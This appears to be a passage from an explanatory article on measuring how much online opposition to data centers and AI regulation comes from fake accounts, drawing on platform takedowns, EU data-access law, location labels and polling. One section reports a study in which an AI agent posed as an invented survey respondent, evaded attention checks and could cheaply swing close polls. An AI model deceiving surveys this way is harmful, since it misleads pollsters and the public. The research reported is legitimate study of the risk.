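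A platform could use its records to estimate the automated share directly. Its staff could examine, for example, 2,000 accounts drawn at random from all those that had posted about the bill. If they found 120 automated accounts, the share would be 6%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 7% before allowing for the reviewers' errors. Published estimates of this kind are hard to find for any debate about AI. Platforms instead announce how many suspected fake accounts they have identified, as X did with 200 accounts that opposed data centers, but those accounts are not a random sample.

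### Effort, reach and effect

Announcements about fake accounts used to come with data. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, according to DiResta. The platforms decided what to remove, and the researchers then studied what the accounts had done and whether anyone had paid attention to them.

The last big release from the old Twitter came on October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. It covered six networks that had targeted the US midterms. Twitter had connected three of them to China and three to Iran. Together they had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements.

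DiResta's rule for such data is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The number of tweets measures effort. Likes and views measure reach, though imperfectly, since accounts in a network often like each other's posts. None of these counts shows whether anyone changed their mind or their vote.

However, an observer who estimates a movement's size by counting tweets will include those that nobody liked. Suppose real people had posted 5 million tweets in the same arguments, and 60% of those had at least one like. The six networks would have written 12% of all the tweets but less than 4% of the tweets with a like. Repeating a count without the posts that nobody liked is therefore an easy way to check how much it depends on accounts without an audience. This also removes posts by real people with few followers, so the second count is not necessarily more accurate.

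The 2022 data could not be used to estimate an automated share even for the midterms, because they covered only networks that Twitter had caught and identified accounts as inauthentic without showing how much of their posting was automated. One platform may also miss accounts that another has found. The Stanford team later found that accounts Meta had already identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China. According to DiResta, the Washington Post was reporting by early 2024 that X had largely withdrawn from the arrangements companies used to share such findings.

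Archives kept by outsiders fill part of the gap. Clemson's collection of posts from suspended accounts let Linvill check X's August announcement. But such an archive preserves accounts' public posts but not their login records, and it can't include accounts that X never suspended.

### What European law has opened so far

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the main attempt to replace voluntary data sharing with a legal duty. It applies to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can ask these platforms for public data, such as posts and like counts. They can also apply for non-public data under separate rules, which took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). That data could in principle include the login and device records that matter most here.

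Researchers apply for non-public data through national regulators, mostly Ireland's, because most of the big platforms have their EU headquarters there. The regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The law firm Matheson expected the Irish regulator to issue its first formal request to a platform soon.

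Even an approved application might not help with an American dispute. Applicants can be based outside Europe, but they must belong to a research institution and be studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate. A study of bots in the argument over the EU's AI rules would probably qualify, but it would be much harder to justify one on the argument over a Utah data center. A study that covered four platforms would need four applications.

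Access to public data is further along, partly because the European Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to provide public data free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping (collecting posts automatically from the website), although a board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The court has not yet settled the legal questions, and Tech Policy Press warned that a successful appeal by X could change what platforms must provide to researchers.

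The data researchers get this way can be badly incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe an audit of the tools Meta and TikTok already offer in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, their team used test accounts to record every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the official tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had found a violation of its rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. The tools also left out labels showing that a platform had restricted a post or marked it as AI-generated.

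New fake accounts tend to have few followers and short lives, so these gaps could remove almost all of them from the data. Suppose fake accounts wrote 1,000 of 10,000 Instagram posts about an AI bill. If the follower minimum excludes 90% of the fake accounts' posts and 45% of everyone else's, 100 fake posts and 4,950 real ones remain. The data is then missing about half of all posts, close to the 49% that the audit found, and the fake share has dropped from 10% to 2% before anyone runs a detector.

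### Where an account is run from

The location labels that X introduced in November 2025 show roughly where an account's operator is and whether they may be using a VPN. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* reports that the labels placed "Ivanka News" in Nigeria, "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco and "Native American Soul" in Bangladesh, among others. The article blames platform programs that pay the owners of popular accounts.

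The location labels work best on groups of accounts. The Insider's *Networks of MAGA bots posing as Americans and featuring AI errors* describes more than 200 pro-Trump accounts that the Bot Blocker project traced to Vietnam. Nearly all of them claimed to be in Boston, and many shared a birth date. Travel or an error by X could explain one mismatched location, but not the same mismatch across so many accounts.

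The label is less reliable for a single account. The Insider notes that X does not always give a precise location, and Bot Blocker found a supposed Trump supporter whose account was linked only to the US but had posted in Chinese, probably through a VPN. Conversely, an American who uses a VPN for privacy may appear to be abroad.

### Asking people instead

Random phone polls reach people whether or not they post online, and a bot farm can't inflate the results by opening more accounts. Several pollsters asked Americans about data centers in 2026.

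| Poll | When | Question | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | January | Effect on the environment | 39% | 4% |
| Gallup | March | AI data centers in your area | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg | February–March | New data centers in your area | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg | June–July | New data centers in your area | 61% | 14% |
| Economist/YouGov | August | Good or bad for the country | 47% | 24% |
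| Deseret News/Hinckley | By June | The Stratos project (Utah voters) | 60% | 26% |

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, report 71% and 49% opposed, respectively. The surveys asked much the same question at about the same time, but the results probably differ because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's spring survey and 72% in Gallup's. By summer, the Annenberg figure, calculated in the same way, had reached 81%.

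This agreement is reassuring because the two polls reached people differently. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults in a random telephone survey, according to The Washington Times (2026), while most of the 1,320 people in Annenberg's summer survey answered online. But the variation between questions is a reason for caution. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers, and most people did not call them either mostly good or mostly bad for the environment. Someone who doesn't want a data center next door may not belong to any movement against them.

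The polls on AI regulation are at least as lopsided. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% said too much and 22% said about the right amount. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive group that also advises on political messaging, but its result is close to Annenberg's, and it also found majorities in both parties for more regulation. A September AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Ahead of the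 Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey that also found a majority for more regulation.

Someone could give any of these answers without supporting a particular bill. A person who wants "more regulation" might prefer one federal law or fifty state laws, and the industry's super PAC and its critics disagree on that choice.

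The polls do rule out the claim that opposition to data centers exists only because of fake accounts. In August the former congressman Chris Stewart, founder of a group that favors AI safeguards, told Deseret News that the number of Chinese accounts working against data centers was not 200 but "probably 200,000". A poll cannot refute that, because it doesn't count accounts. But Gallup's interviewers did find people who were opposed, and those people would remain even if X deleted all 200,000 accounts.

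It is harder to rule out that fake accounts helped form those opinions, because people may have read their posts before being polled. Views were changing, as opposition rose 12 points between the two Annenberg surveys. The known Chinese posts are an unlikely cause, because they had almost no audience. They had also focused on household electricity bills, but when Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words, opponents most often mentioned the resources that data centers use, such as water and energy. Only about a fifth gave economic reasons of any kind. These answers are at most suggestive, because people may forget where an opinion came from.

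### Why a poll cannot give the automated share

It is tempting to compare a poll with what people post and blame bots for the difference. If *o* is the share of posts that oppose data centers, and *h* is the share that would oppose them if only real people posted, then

fake share of posts = (*o* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

provided that every fake post is on the opposing side. The trouble is *h*. A poll gives the split among people, and turning that into a split among posts requires knowing how often each side posts.

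Suppose 90% of the posts that take a side on local data centers are against them. In Annenberg's summer poll, 61% of respondents were against them and 14% were for them.

| Opponents post, compared with supporters | Expected share of real posts against | Fake share needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| As often | 81% | 46% |
| 1.5 times as often | 87% | 25% |
| Twice as often | 90% | 3% |

The same poll and posts are therefore compatible with almost no fake posts or with nearly half being fake. Opponents could easily post twice as often, because people angry about a plan have more reason to write about it than people mildly in favor. In Gallup's poll, 48% were strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favor. If both sides have fake accounts, the split among posts could match the poll exactly while most posts were fake.

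This matters less to someone who only wants to know how many people hold an opinion, because they can use the poll instead of counting posts. Posts, petitions and consultation responses are still necessary for learning who cares enough to act, what their arguments are, and what people think in a town too small for a poll.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Bots can also answer online polls. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published an experiment in the journal PNAS with an AI agent that took surveys as an invented person. Its answers fit the person's age, education and income, and it kept its earlier answers in memory. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 such responses, at about five cents each, to each of seven national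 polls before the 2024 election would have changed which candidate led.

Those polls were close, and creating a large majority or a large shift takes far more fake respondents. To lift opposition from 49% to 61% in a survey the size of Annenberg's, about 310 of the 1,320 respondents would have to be agents that all expressed opposition. At Westwood's price they would cost about $16, so the difficulty of getting them into the sample is what protects the poll.

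Whether a poll can check the estimate depends on how the pollster finds people. Anyone can volunteer for an opt-in panel such as YouGov's, so someone running automated accounts could try to enroll hundreds of invented members. Panel companies can look for fake members using identity checks and device records, but outsiders can't see that data and have to trust the company, as they do with X.

Other pollsters, including Pew and AP-NORC, recruit mainly by drawing home addresses at random and inviting the people who live there. Suppose a pollster writes to 10,000 of the roughly 130 million households in the US. An operator who controlled the mail at 1,000 addresses would receive an invitation in about one of every 13 such mailings. Random telephone polls have a similar defense, because an AI voice can answer only if the pollster dials its number.

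Real people invited to take a survey could still have a chatbot fill it in and keep the reward. This would make the answers worse, but it would not let a campaign choose what they say. Gallup's telephone poll and Annenberg's mostly online poll also had similar results, which is evidence against heavy contamination, at least as of March.

### Proof of personhood

Some technologists would rather stop fake accounts from being counted at all. Under a proof-of-personhood scheme, each person gets one digital credential and uses it to show a website that they are human and have not already signed up. Cryptography can let the website check this without learning the person's name. A petition on AI rules could then accept one signature per credential, so a person could no longer sign 1,000 times by using 1,000 email addresses.

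Somebody first has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials, which creates a privacy risk. World, the best-known scheme, scans people's irises. Other schemes could rely on passports or government records, which would leave out people without documents and worry anyone who has reason to fear the authorities. A mistake or a leak in such a system could expose people who post anonymously for good reasons, including AI company employees who criticize their employers.

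A credential also doesn't prove that a person still runs the account, since its owner can sell the credential or hand the account over to software after signing up. Paid influencers would easily pass verification. If only a tenth of a bill's supporters were willing to have their eyes scanned, a count of verified accounts would miss the rest.
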